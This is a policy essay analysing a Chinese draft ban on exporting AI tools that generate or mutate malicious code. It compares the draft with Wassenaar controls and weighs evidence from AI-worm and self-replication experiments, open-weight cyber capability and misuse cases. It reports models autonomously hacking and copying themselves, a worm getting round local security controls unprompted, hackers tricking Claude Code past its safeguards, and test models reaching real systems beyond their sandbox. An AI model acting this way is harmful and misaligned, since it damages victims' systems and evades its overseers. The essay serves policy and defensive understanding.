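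Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the draft only requires exporters to register, and existing law continues to apply. A company that registered the export of a virus generator today would meet its duty under Announcement No. 48 but might also give prosecutors evidence of a crime. Honest makers of testing tools can register on the ministry's online platform without much risk, but the sellers who worry the ministry most have strong reasons not to.

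Even in final form, the ban would not stop anyone from developing the technology inside China, and some Chinese experts have argued for developing it. In *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* (2021), Fang Binxing and three colleagues listed precise, AI-guided malicious code among the new threats and expected self-evolving attacks. They advised China to build a matching capability as well as defences, and to test that capability so that it would soon be ready for practical use.

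## Evidence that AI can write and spread malicious code

The ministry offered no evidence for its warning, but experiments from 2026 leave little doubt that AI can write code that breaks into computers and spreads. The evidence that non-state actors can get such AI is nearly as strong, because Chinese developers have published capable models that anyone can download. The evidence of harm to critical systems is much weaker, because the documented attacks are mostly spying, theft and extortion, and the most alarming experiments took place on networks with no defences.

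### Worms that plan their own attacks

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself between computers without human help. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But its method of attack was fixed in advance, so a patch for one flaw was enough to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a worm could overcome that limit by using a language model to devise a new attack for each machine.

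The team, mostly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and planted at least one security flaw in each. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single computer and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, whose weights anyone can download and which is small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. In two runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

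Taking control of 23.1 of the 33 machines is a success rate of 70 per cent. The paper gives 73.8 per cent, apparently because the team divided by the 31.3 flaws instead of the 33 machines.

About 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm spread anyway because new copies could retry machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. Better models make fewer such coding errors, and the best models of late 2026 write far better code than a small model from 2025.

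The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used published descriptions of those flaws while it was running, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders usually have some time to patch a newly announced flaw before attackers learn to exploit it, and a worm like this would shorten that time.

The test conditions favoured the worm, though. None of the machines ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and all of them could be broken into. On a real network, weak machines are scattered among well-protected ones. In the main runs, the researchers also supplied the computing power for the model, so the worm did not have to install it on captured machines. They tested that installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiment is strong evidence that a small model can plan and carry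 out attacks, but not that it could get through a well-protected network.

The Toronto team tested the generation of malicious code but not its mutation. They deliberately left out anything that would make the worm harder to detect, including code that changes its own form. However, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round local security controls, although nobody had instructed it to.

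A better example of mutation is PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google described in November 2025. It was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would miss it. Google considered it unfinished and found no sign that it could break into a victim's network. The evidence that AI can mutate malicious code is therefore at an earlier stage than the evidence that AI can generate it.

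### Programs that carry their own model

A malicious program that carries its own AI model is much harder to stop than one that relies on a model run by a company, because the company can cut off access. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often a model could break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a set of model weights onto it and start the copy running. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 per cent for the older Opus 4. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 33 per cent, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights because their own are secret.

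Anthropic's study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), appeared on 12 October, four days before the draft. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a self-replicating program could run on cheap household electronics. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

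Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm could spread across a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted it on one machine and gave it the task of finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

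Nobody has demonstrated an AI worm that runs entirely on television boxes. The model that ran on the boxes was not the one that completed the copying. That model, GLM-5.2, was too large for the simulated devices and directed the worm from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Defenders could have stopped that worm by switching off the server, but Zhou and Freeman warned of a worm with no central point to switch off. By their own rough estimate, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Even then, they expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

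The simulated devices also had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper limit on what would happen in reality. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, went further, Nolan reported. He said that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers' software launched the programs and told them to spread, and that the result still did not support the headline. His criticism of the headline is fair, but it does less to weaken the narrower finding that small models can get themselves running on unfamiliar hardware, where an ordinary worm would get stuck. A criminal would also launch the program and tell it to spread, so those parts of the set-up are realistic enough for a threat that starts with deliberate misuse.

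### How non-state actors can get the technology

Developers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts when a model is closed, but not once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. How far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore a fair measure of how long it takes for the best hacking abilities to become widely available.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI published this estimate on 16 October, the same day as the draft. The lag is longer than the four-month average in overall ability that the group had estimated in May, according to *Open-weight models*, an index of its research on the subject.

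The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar range. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap also depends on the task. In Anthropic's attack tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

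A delay of some months can help defenders. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had now arrived. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

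Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so they have an interest in this comparison. But the nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Better safeguards would help only to a degree, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove those safeguards.

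*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) came closest to showing what an ordinary criminal could do with such a model. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 study these fixes, infer the flaws behind them and write working attacks. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack. Opening a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords.

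Unlike the worm experiments, this one involved current software that about 200 million people use, and the flaws were already in it. Almost any criminal group could afford to do the same. The attacks would work only until the update arrived, but a criminal could repeat the method with each new set of fixes.

The ministry's argument depends on the dangerous technology coming from China, and these results partly support that. The most capable open-weight models for hacking are Chinese, so a criminal who could not get them would have to use a weaker open model or trick a closed one into helping. But the models spread because their developers published them. None of these studies involved a Chinese company selling an attack tool to a foreign buyer, and GLM-5.3's weights are already outside China.

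### What criminals have done

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The victims included health care providers and emergency services, which governments count as critical. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data instead of disabling the victims' systems. The agent helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and drafted the demands.

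The same Anthropic report described a seller of ransomware, malicious code that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not have written the difficult parts without Claude, but offered finished versions, with features for avoiding detection, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This is the documented case closest to what the ministries propose to ban, because AI wrote malicious code for someone who lacked the skill and then sold it. But the model was American and closed, so a Chinese export rule would have made no difference. Anthropic could ban the seller's account, which it could not have done if the seller had downloaded an open model.

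The problem appeared to be growing by late October 2026, when a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that some people took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks became real. But disclosures are weak evidence of crime, because defenders also find and announce flaws, and many now use AI to do so. Lambert also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautioned that thieves had long robbed that industry. Emergency response teams were strained that month, which Lambert was inclined to see as a sign that the system was working.

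### What states have done

The best-known case of state use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Guan and colleagues, the hackers tricked Claude Code into ignoring its safeguards, and the agent then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, including scouting the networks, developing attacks, and stealing passwords and data. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

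The Chinese government routinely responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes hacking and that its accusers lack proof. Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who was behind the campaign, so the attribution depends largely on trust in the company. Anthropic's account of what the agent did is more reliable, since the company could see the activity on its own servers.

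If the attribution is right, it is awkward for the ministry, whose warning did not mention states. According to Anthropic, the hackers used little malware of their own and relied mostly on existing open-source security tools, which the agent operated at great speed. Such an agent is very dangerous even if it never writes a virus, but the proposed ban, which concerns generating and altering malicious code, might not cover it.

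Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a Russian government hacking group, had used a malicious program in Ukraine that used Alibaba's Qwen model to generate commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face, an American website that hosts open models. This is a case of a Chinese model generating harmful commands for a foreign attacker, the kind of example that the spokesperson did not give. But the commands were short and simple, and many other models could have written them.

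The United States is also building this capability. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. This helps explain why Chinese security officials worry about American models.

### Accidents during testing

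In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had compromised real computer systems during a security test, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the simulation was connected to the internet, and the models treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, a model got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

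These incidents are better evidence for the ministry's aim of keeping AI under human control than any of the criminal cases, because people gave the orders in those cases. The incidents happened inside leading American companies that were testing their own models without the safeguards used in the public versions. Stricter testing rules would address that danger more directly than export limits.

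### A Chinese specialist's assessment

On 17 October, the day after the ministries published the draft, the science ministry's newspaper, 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*), carried an assessment of AI worms from Wang Liejun, a security specialist at Qi'anxin, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies. Wang did not think the warnings were alarmist in the long run, but he saw "very limited" scope for such worms to spread at present and no need yet to treat them as a serious threat (张, *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战*, 2026). Security companies tend to gain when customers are afraid, which makes his assessment more credible.

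Wang's reassurance covered worms driven by language models, not people who use AI to write ordinary malware or find flaws. Those uses were closer to the concerns that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had raised in September. Professor Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, an American academic quoted in the same article as Wang, likewise considered people who use AI to improve their attacks a greater danger than AI that escapes control. Both views fit the evidence, which is much stronger that AI can help criminals than that it can operate as an independent worm.

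Wang supported the ministry's concern about mutation on one technical point, saying that signature-based detection works poorly against AI worms. He advised defenders to watch for suspicious chains of events, such as a device that keeps scanning its neighbours and then downloads a very large model file. Anthropic's researchers made a similar suggestion. A worm that carries its own model has to move several gigabytes of data to each new victim, and internet providers can look for that traffic. The traffic may make an AI worm easier to notice than WannaCry was.

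The damage such a worm could do to critical systems depends on how well their operators protect them. WannaCry disrupted hospitals through a single flaw for which a patch had existed for months, and the Toronto team took its planted flaws from lists of those that attackers use in practice. Serious harm is therefore plausible wherever operators neglect updates, although no documented AI-driven worm has caused it. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the worm study, called it a "wake-up call" for developing countermeasures, according to Scientific American. Wang suggested mostly basic measures, which work against malicious code from any country: manufacturers should stop shipping cheap devices with default passwords and outdated software, and users should install updates, close unneeded ports and keep smart devices off office networks.

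## How well the scope of the draft fits the safety reason

An export control reduces the danger of malicious code only if it keeps the technology from people who would misuse it. By that standard, the draft is too broad, because most of its AI entries have little to do with malicious code. It is also too narrow, because its exemptions would let companies publish general models that are good at writing such code.

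### The other AI entries

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, gives the fullest public account of the tests in the annex. The main thresholds it gives match Token Runner's.

| Technology | Proposed rule | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on core data, then offered as a service | Ban | The data alone |
| Models trained on important data, then offered as a service | Licence | The data alone |
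| Large models | Licence | Any one of: 10²⁶ training operations; 2 trillion parameters; a place in the global top ten |
| Advanced agents | Licence | Any one of: planning in 20 steps; 60 agents working at once; 200 outside tools |
| Fast-reacting agents | Licence | All of: 20 steps of decision depth or 10 agents at once; a response within 200 milliseconds while controlling 10 units; better than 90% of humans at standard games |
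| Agents built for sensitive state systems | Ban | Purpose, plus the performance level set for agents that need a licence |
| Chip design | Licence | Features such as manufacture at 14 nanometres or below, or advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The two entries on training data have a good security reason, though the spokesperson gave a different one. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a foreigner who held the weights might recover secrets from them. Chinese law ranks "important data" below core data, which explains why the ministries chose a licence for models trained on important data and a ban for those trained on core data. Both rules apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. This is sensible because a small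 model can leak a secret as easily as a large one. But users can sometimes get a model to repeat memorised text by prompting it. The exemption for API access therefore leaves part of the risk in place, since it covers restricted models, apparently including those trained on important data.

Of the items outside the cyber entries, large models have the strongest connection to malicious code, because a good general model can write attack code. None of the three tests measures that ability, and two of them measure size. The Toronto worm needed only a small model, and Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself between computers, has about one seventy-fourth of the draft's parameter threshold.

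A model can also meet one size test but not the other. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token, and many of the largest models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. A model that has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion operations to train, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its parameter count. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, though the British testers found it to be only months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

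The top-ten test would cover some strong models that are too small for the other two tests. According to Token Runner, the annex defines it as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model's rank depends on its competitors, so the test would stop covering a model once ten better ones appeared, even though the model could still write the same attack code. This is reasonable security policy if attackers could switch to one of the ten better models, but they cannot download those that are closed. The test fits the aim of protecting a technical lead much better, because a country loses little by exporting technology that others have surpassed.

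It is also unclear which rankings count. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the evaluations concern performance, use or efficiency and that the draft names no particular ranking. If a ranking by use is enough, a model might need a licence because it is popular, and popularity is a poor measure of danger.

The security case for controlling advanced agents is stronger than the one the spokesperson made. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign relied on such an agent far more than on new malicious code. But the accuracy requirements fit a good office assistant just as well as a good hacking agent. In the planning test, the agent must break down tasks with at least 80 per cent accuracy and succeed at 90 per cent of the subtasks. In the tool test, it must choose the right tool at least 90 per cent of the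 time. Rong expects that productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai might need licences if the companies moved them abroad.

Meta's attempt to buy the developer of the agent Manus is another possible explanation for the agent entries. The company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal had ended. Rong considers the case an important impetus for the new controls. The dispute was over who would own a valuable Chinese technology, and objecting to the sale did not require any concern about malicious code.

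The entry on fast-reacting agents covers software that controls at least ten units at once and responds within a fifth of a second. Such software could direct a group of drones. Rong links the entry to defence technology, and military use is a sufficient security reason for it without any reference to malicious code. The same thresholds might also cover the decision engines behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase, although the companies could still sell the games.

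The ban on agents for sensitive state systems is probably meant to protect secrets, but the performance threshold fits that reason badly. An agent that plans in 15 steps could reveal as much about a power grid's defences as one that plans in 20, but the ban would cover only agents that reach the required level. The ministries may think that weak agents have no access to anything important, though a simple program can hold very sensitive information. The threshold makes more sense if the ministries also want to keep their best agent technology in China.

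The malicious-code argument barely applies to computing clusters. The cluster entries cover ways of connecting more than 10,000 accelerator chips at high speed, scheduling the traffic between them, combining different kinds of chip, and continuing a training run when some chips fail. Clusters of this size are run by foreign governments and large companies, not criminal groups, and could be used to train models for any purpose, including military ones. That is a real strategic concern about rival states, but the spokesperson warned about non-state actors and malicious entities.

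The draft also treats computing centres abroad differently depending on who owns them. Rong writes that a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete 10,000-chip centre to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, but could get an automatic licence to build and run its own centre in the same country. The machines and know-how might be identical in both cases. According to EconoTimes, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing would rather keep research and intellectual property in China while companies earn money by running services for foreign customers. The rules on clusters fit this description well.

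The case for an industrial motive is strongest for chip design. The entries cover processors, flash storage and memory, and Rong considers the thresholds rather low. Manufacturers first reached 14 nanometres more than a decade ago. A hacker who wanted computing power would buy or rent finished chips, and the ministries would not restrict exports of those. According to Rong, the main purpose is to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures. Even the designs could leave China with an automatic licence when a Chinese company had its chips manufactured abroad. The foreign manufacturer would then receive detailed design files, but the Chinese company would get chips it might be unable to make at home. Some of these chips have military uses, which gives the state another reason to control the designs, but that reason fits better under the export-control regime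 for dual-use items.

Besides models, agents and clusters, the ministries named information processing as a group of AI technologies. The two cyber entries, malicious code and vulnerability discovery, probably belong to it, since neither fits the other groups. The malicious-code argument fully covers the first entry and largely covers the second. It gives some support to the entries on large models and advanced agents, and almost none to the rest.

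Protecting an industrial lead would not be a new use of the catalogue. CSET interpreted the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. State media have openly described a similar aim this time. Global Times quoted analysts who said that updating the catalogue was necessary for national security and to prevent the outflow of core technologies, and China Daily attributed the aim of protecting core technologies to both officials and experts. Officials can regard a lead in AI as a matter of national security in itself, but that is a much broader claim than saying that malicious code is dangerous, and the spokesperson did not argue for it.

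### The exemptions

Yuyuan Tantian noted that the spokesperson gave more detail about what the ministries would leave alone than about what they would control. For large models, the main exemption covers API access, apps, websites and software sold as an online service. This exemption has a clear safety rationale because the developer can still refuse requests and close accounts, although the criminal who used Claude Code showed that these measures can fail.

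The same reasoning explains the easier terms for a company's own cloud abroad. Running a restricted model on servers outside China counts as an export, but the company may get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud or the risk is similarly controllable. Many companies rent servers instead. Reuters, citing a person briefed on the matter, reported that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. The answer could also affect API access. If a Chinese company serves foreign customers from rented machines in Singapore, the weights have already left China, so the service might involve an export under the spokesperson's test.

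"Lightweight" use on devices (本地端侧轻量化部署) fits that test less well. A phone maker that installs a reduced version of a restricted model on phones abroad is sending a model out of China, but the spokesperson said the controls do not cover this. Presumably the ministries expect a model that fits on a phone to be too weak to matter. That may be true of most such models today, but small models are improving quickly, as Anthropic's experiments with household devices showed. The spokesperson did not say how small a version must be to count as lightweight. A skilled user may be able to extract the model's weights from a phone and remove the safeguards.

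The exemptions for online access and for use on devices apply to "restricted" large models (限制类大模型). The spokesperson did not extend them to prohibited technology, so a company could not rely on them to offer foreigners a model trained on core data.

The exemption for public technology is the only one that clearly applies to prohibited technology. MOFCOM's announcement lists all 23 AI technologies together and then excludes whatever is already public, without separating bans from licences. The proposed ban would therefore not apply to a malicious-code generator that anyone can already download. This limit is sensible because an export rule cannot recall a published program, but it means the ban could protect only against tools that are still private.

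A company could not avoid the ban by publishing its tool first. The spokesperson offered automatic licences for open-source releases, which implies that the ministries treat a new release as an export. A prohibited technology cannot get any licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes past releases of large models, which are outside the controls, from future ones, which can get automatic licences.

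It is less clear how the ban would apply to new academic papers. Suppose a Chinese researcher discovers a better way for a model to disguise malicious code and wants to publish it so that antivirus companies can prepare. The exemption covers only papers that have already been published, and the spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licences does not mention papers. The researcher could argue that publishing a paper is not a technology export under the 2001 regulations, but the ministries evidently count releasing software for free, which doesn't obviously meet that definition either. If they treated papers the same way, the ban would stop some useful defensive research from reaching foreign readers.

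The automatic licences would cover open-source releases, companies' own computing centres and chip manufacture abroad, work on international standards, and joint research that uses foreign resources. These exemptions are for technology that needs a licence, so they should not apply to technology under the malicious-code ban. The safety reasoning is weak for joint research, because a foreign laboratory that helps to develop a model may end up with a copy of it. The ministries could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to projects in which the Chinese partner keeps control of the weights, but the spokesperson mentioned no such condition.

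The promise of "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization is the vaguest of all, since the spokesperson did not say what the help would be or limit it to restricted technology. The ministries are unlikely to let a general promise override a ban, though a sentence in the final text could rule this out. Membership is a poor guide to safety in any case, because a criminal can steal software from a ministry in a member state as easily as from one elsewhere, and nothing in the JRJ reprint of the statement requires members to protect what they receive.

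### One model, four routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and has not yet published the weights. The model is a general coding assistant, so the malicious-code ban, read narrowly, would not apply to it. It is very good at writing attack code, but the company has trained it to refuse criminal requests. A foreign user could get access to it in four ways.

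| Route | Proposed rule | Who could misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| API, with the weights in China | No licence | Customers who get past the safeguards |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | The same customers, and anyone who gets into the servers |
| The client's servers abroad | Licence after a full review | The client, its staff and anyone who steals the copy |
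| Open release | Automatic licence | Anyone, with no way to withdraw the model |

The danger increases down the table. The rule gets stricter over the first three routes, then becomes much looser for the fourth.

A foreign user with API access receives only the model's answers. Some of those answers might be working attack code, and the developer might notice too late, but it could then block the user and give the evidence to the police. A user could also collect many answers over time and train another model on them, which would copy some of the ability without the weights leaving China.

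A developer has the same control over its customers on its overseas cloud as on its domestic one. The additional danger comes from people who can reach the machines, such as local employees, burglars, hackers and the host country's authorities. An automatic licence is defensible if the company guards its servers well, and requiring it to show this would make the exemption safer.

The ordinary licence procedure is most useful when the model is to be installed on the client's servers. Officials can ask who the client is, what it wants the model for and how it will protect the weights, and they can deny the licence. But once they grant it, neither they nor the developer can see what the client does with the model. The client, or a thief who copies the model, can retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

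If the model is released openly, all of these people can get it, and so can criminals whom no official would have approved as buyers. The company would need a licence, but could get it automatically. The model would then be public technology, and the client from the third route could download and install it without a licence.

The company can therefore avoid the full review by giving the model away. Rong writes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real restriction despite their size, whereas the closed ERNIE 5.0 could not use the exemption for public technology. The strict part of the licence rule would mostly affect companies that want to keep their weights secret and sell copies to selected clients. This helps protect trade secrets but does much less to keep attack code from criminals, who can use the models that other companies publish.

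### GLM-5.3 as a test case

The closest real equivalent of the model in this example is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published about seven weeks before the draft. EconoTimes reported that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it evaluated for cyber work, and about four months behind the American frontier on its combined benchmarks. In an Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

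The draft would not restore control over GLM-5.3. The model is already public, so the ministries would exclude it regardless of its size or rank.

If the rules had been in force in August, GLM-5.3's hacking ability would not by itself have made it a restricted large model, because the ministries propose no test of hacking ability for the large-model entry. Z.ai would have needed a licence under that entry only if the model had passed a size threshold or ranked in the global top ten. It could then have applied for an automatic licence as an open-source release, and the two weeks between the launch and the publication of the weights would probably have been more than enough time to get one. The licence rule for vulnerability discovery might also have applied, but an automatic licence would probably have been available under that rule too.

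The ban would have stopped the release only if the ministries had treated a general coding model as malicious-code technology. Early interim registrations suggest that they do not want to interfere with open releases. By 23 October, within a week of the announcement, two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Registration is only a reporting duty, so this is weak evidence of how the ministries would treat a more dangerous model.

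Two lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that since a first version some months earlier, officials had kept adjusting the AI control points to follow developments in the industry. Officials almost certainly knew about GLM-5.3 and could have added a test of cyber ability to the large-model entry after its release, but the published thresholds contain none.

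### Whether the exemptions undo the safety case

The natural objection is that the ministries would ban exporting a virus generator but let anyone publish a model that a competent person could turn into one. A foreign criminal could download GLM-5.3 or its successor, retrain it on a collection of viruses and get much the same tool as the banned one. This would happen outside China, where Chinese export law has little practical force. If the harm could be as grave as the spokesperson claimed, the exemption for open release looks like a serious mistake.

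A partial defence of the ban is that it covers specialised tools, which add something to a general model. Retraining a model takes skill, computing power and suitable data, and many criminals would rather buy a finished product. The seller who made ransomware with Claude in 2025 offered it to such buyers. Banning the export of these products would make crime somewhat harder for people who cannot build their own, even if it did not stop those who can. This defence works for a narrow ban, but it weakens as general models improve, because each generation needs less retraining and less skill from its user.

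The Chinese government also has goals besides preventing cyberattacks. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but also to strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees this as a familiar position in Chinese policy, in which the government recognises that development and security can conflict but insists on having both. Open models have also won Chinese companies a large following abroad. Start-ups and research institutions around the world now rely on them as an alternative to American products, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). A government may reasonably accept some risk for benefits of this size.

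The ministries seem to have chosen this deliberately. RANE reported that in July officials were considering export restrictions that might have covered both open-weight and closed models. They also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law. The October draft is strict about technology that companies keep private but lenient about models they give away, which suggests officials worried more about losing secrets than about what foreigners might do with a published model.

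Yuyuan Tantian offers a different defence, that openness itself improves safety. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangerous behaviour takes far fewer, so open weights let many more researchers and governments examine it and reproduce its faults. Small teams can also use open models to build security tools cheaply. Both points are correct and are good reasons to value open models. But a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove it from the copies that criminals already have. The argument supports much more strongly letting outside experts test a model before release, which a developer can arrange without publishing the weights.

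The ministries could combine the two aims with little sacrifice. They could keep the automatic licence for most open releases but require a cyber test first for the most capable models, with a full review for any that proved very good at writing attacks. China already has some of the means to do this, since a state research institute has begun to certify vulnerability-discovery agents. Such a test would have applied to GLM-5.3 because of its capabilities, regardless of its parameter count or ranking.

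## Foreign controls on hacking tools and AI models

The spokesperson defended the draft partly on the grounds that all major economies control exports to some degree. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea all regularly manage technology exports. That is true, but it could justify almost any export rule. A stricter test is whether other governments control the same technologies in a similar way and for similar reasons. Dozens of governments have agreed to control tools for producing malicious code, though they require licences rather than banning exports. There is much less precedent for controlling AI models. The US government has twice tried to restrict their export and withdrawn both measures.

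### Tools that produce "intrusion software"

The closest parallel to the malicious-code ban comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that has met since 1996 to agree on lists of arms and dual-use items. Members apply the lists, which are not legally binding, through their own laws, and each decides whether to grant a licence.

In 2013 the Wassenaar members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to their control list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traced the change to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company for supplying such equipment to Libya, and campaigners pressed the British government to restrict similar sales. Britain and France then negotiated the new controls. The American digital-rights group EFF (2015) and other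 organisations later cited wide-ranging evidence of such abuses, but worried that the controls were too broad.

The EU has copied the Wassenaar definition into its own control list, most recently in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). To count as intrusion software, a program must meet two conditions:

- Someone has specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat protective measures, such as running suspicious programs in isolation.
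- It extracts or changes data on the device, or diverts another program from its normal course so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Most modern spyware and much ransomware would qualify as intrusion software. The members control the know-how for developing such software, and systems and software specially designed to generate it, deliver it, or command it once it is on the victim's device. Hinck's example of such a system is the surveillance package that the company Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies. The members do not control intrusion software itself, probably because security researchers have to exchange malicious code to study it. If the code were on the list, an antivirus company might need a licence to send a captured virus to a colleague abroad.

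The Wassenaar text already covers much of what the Chinese ministries want to ban. A program built to make a language model write spyware that antivirus software misses is "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. A mutation tool probably qualifies too, because a virus altered to escape detection meets the definition of intrusion software. The Wassenaar text is broader in that it covers tools that alter code by fixed rules, which the Chinese ban would apparently not cover. A general coding model falls outside the Wassenaar text because it isn't specially designed to generate intrusion software, which is close to the narrow reading of the Chinese ban.

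The draft appears to exempt the viruses that a banned generator produces. This also seems less strange when compared with the Wassenaar controls, because the members deliberately accepted much the same result.

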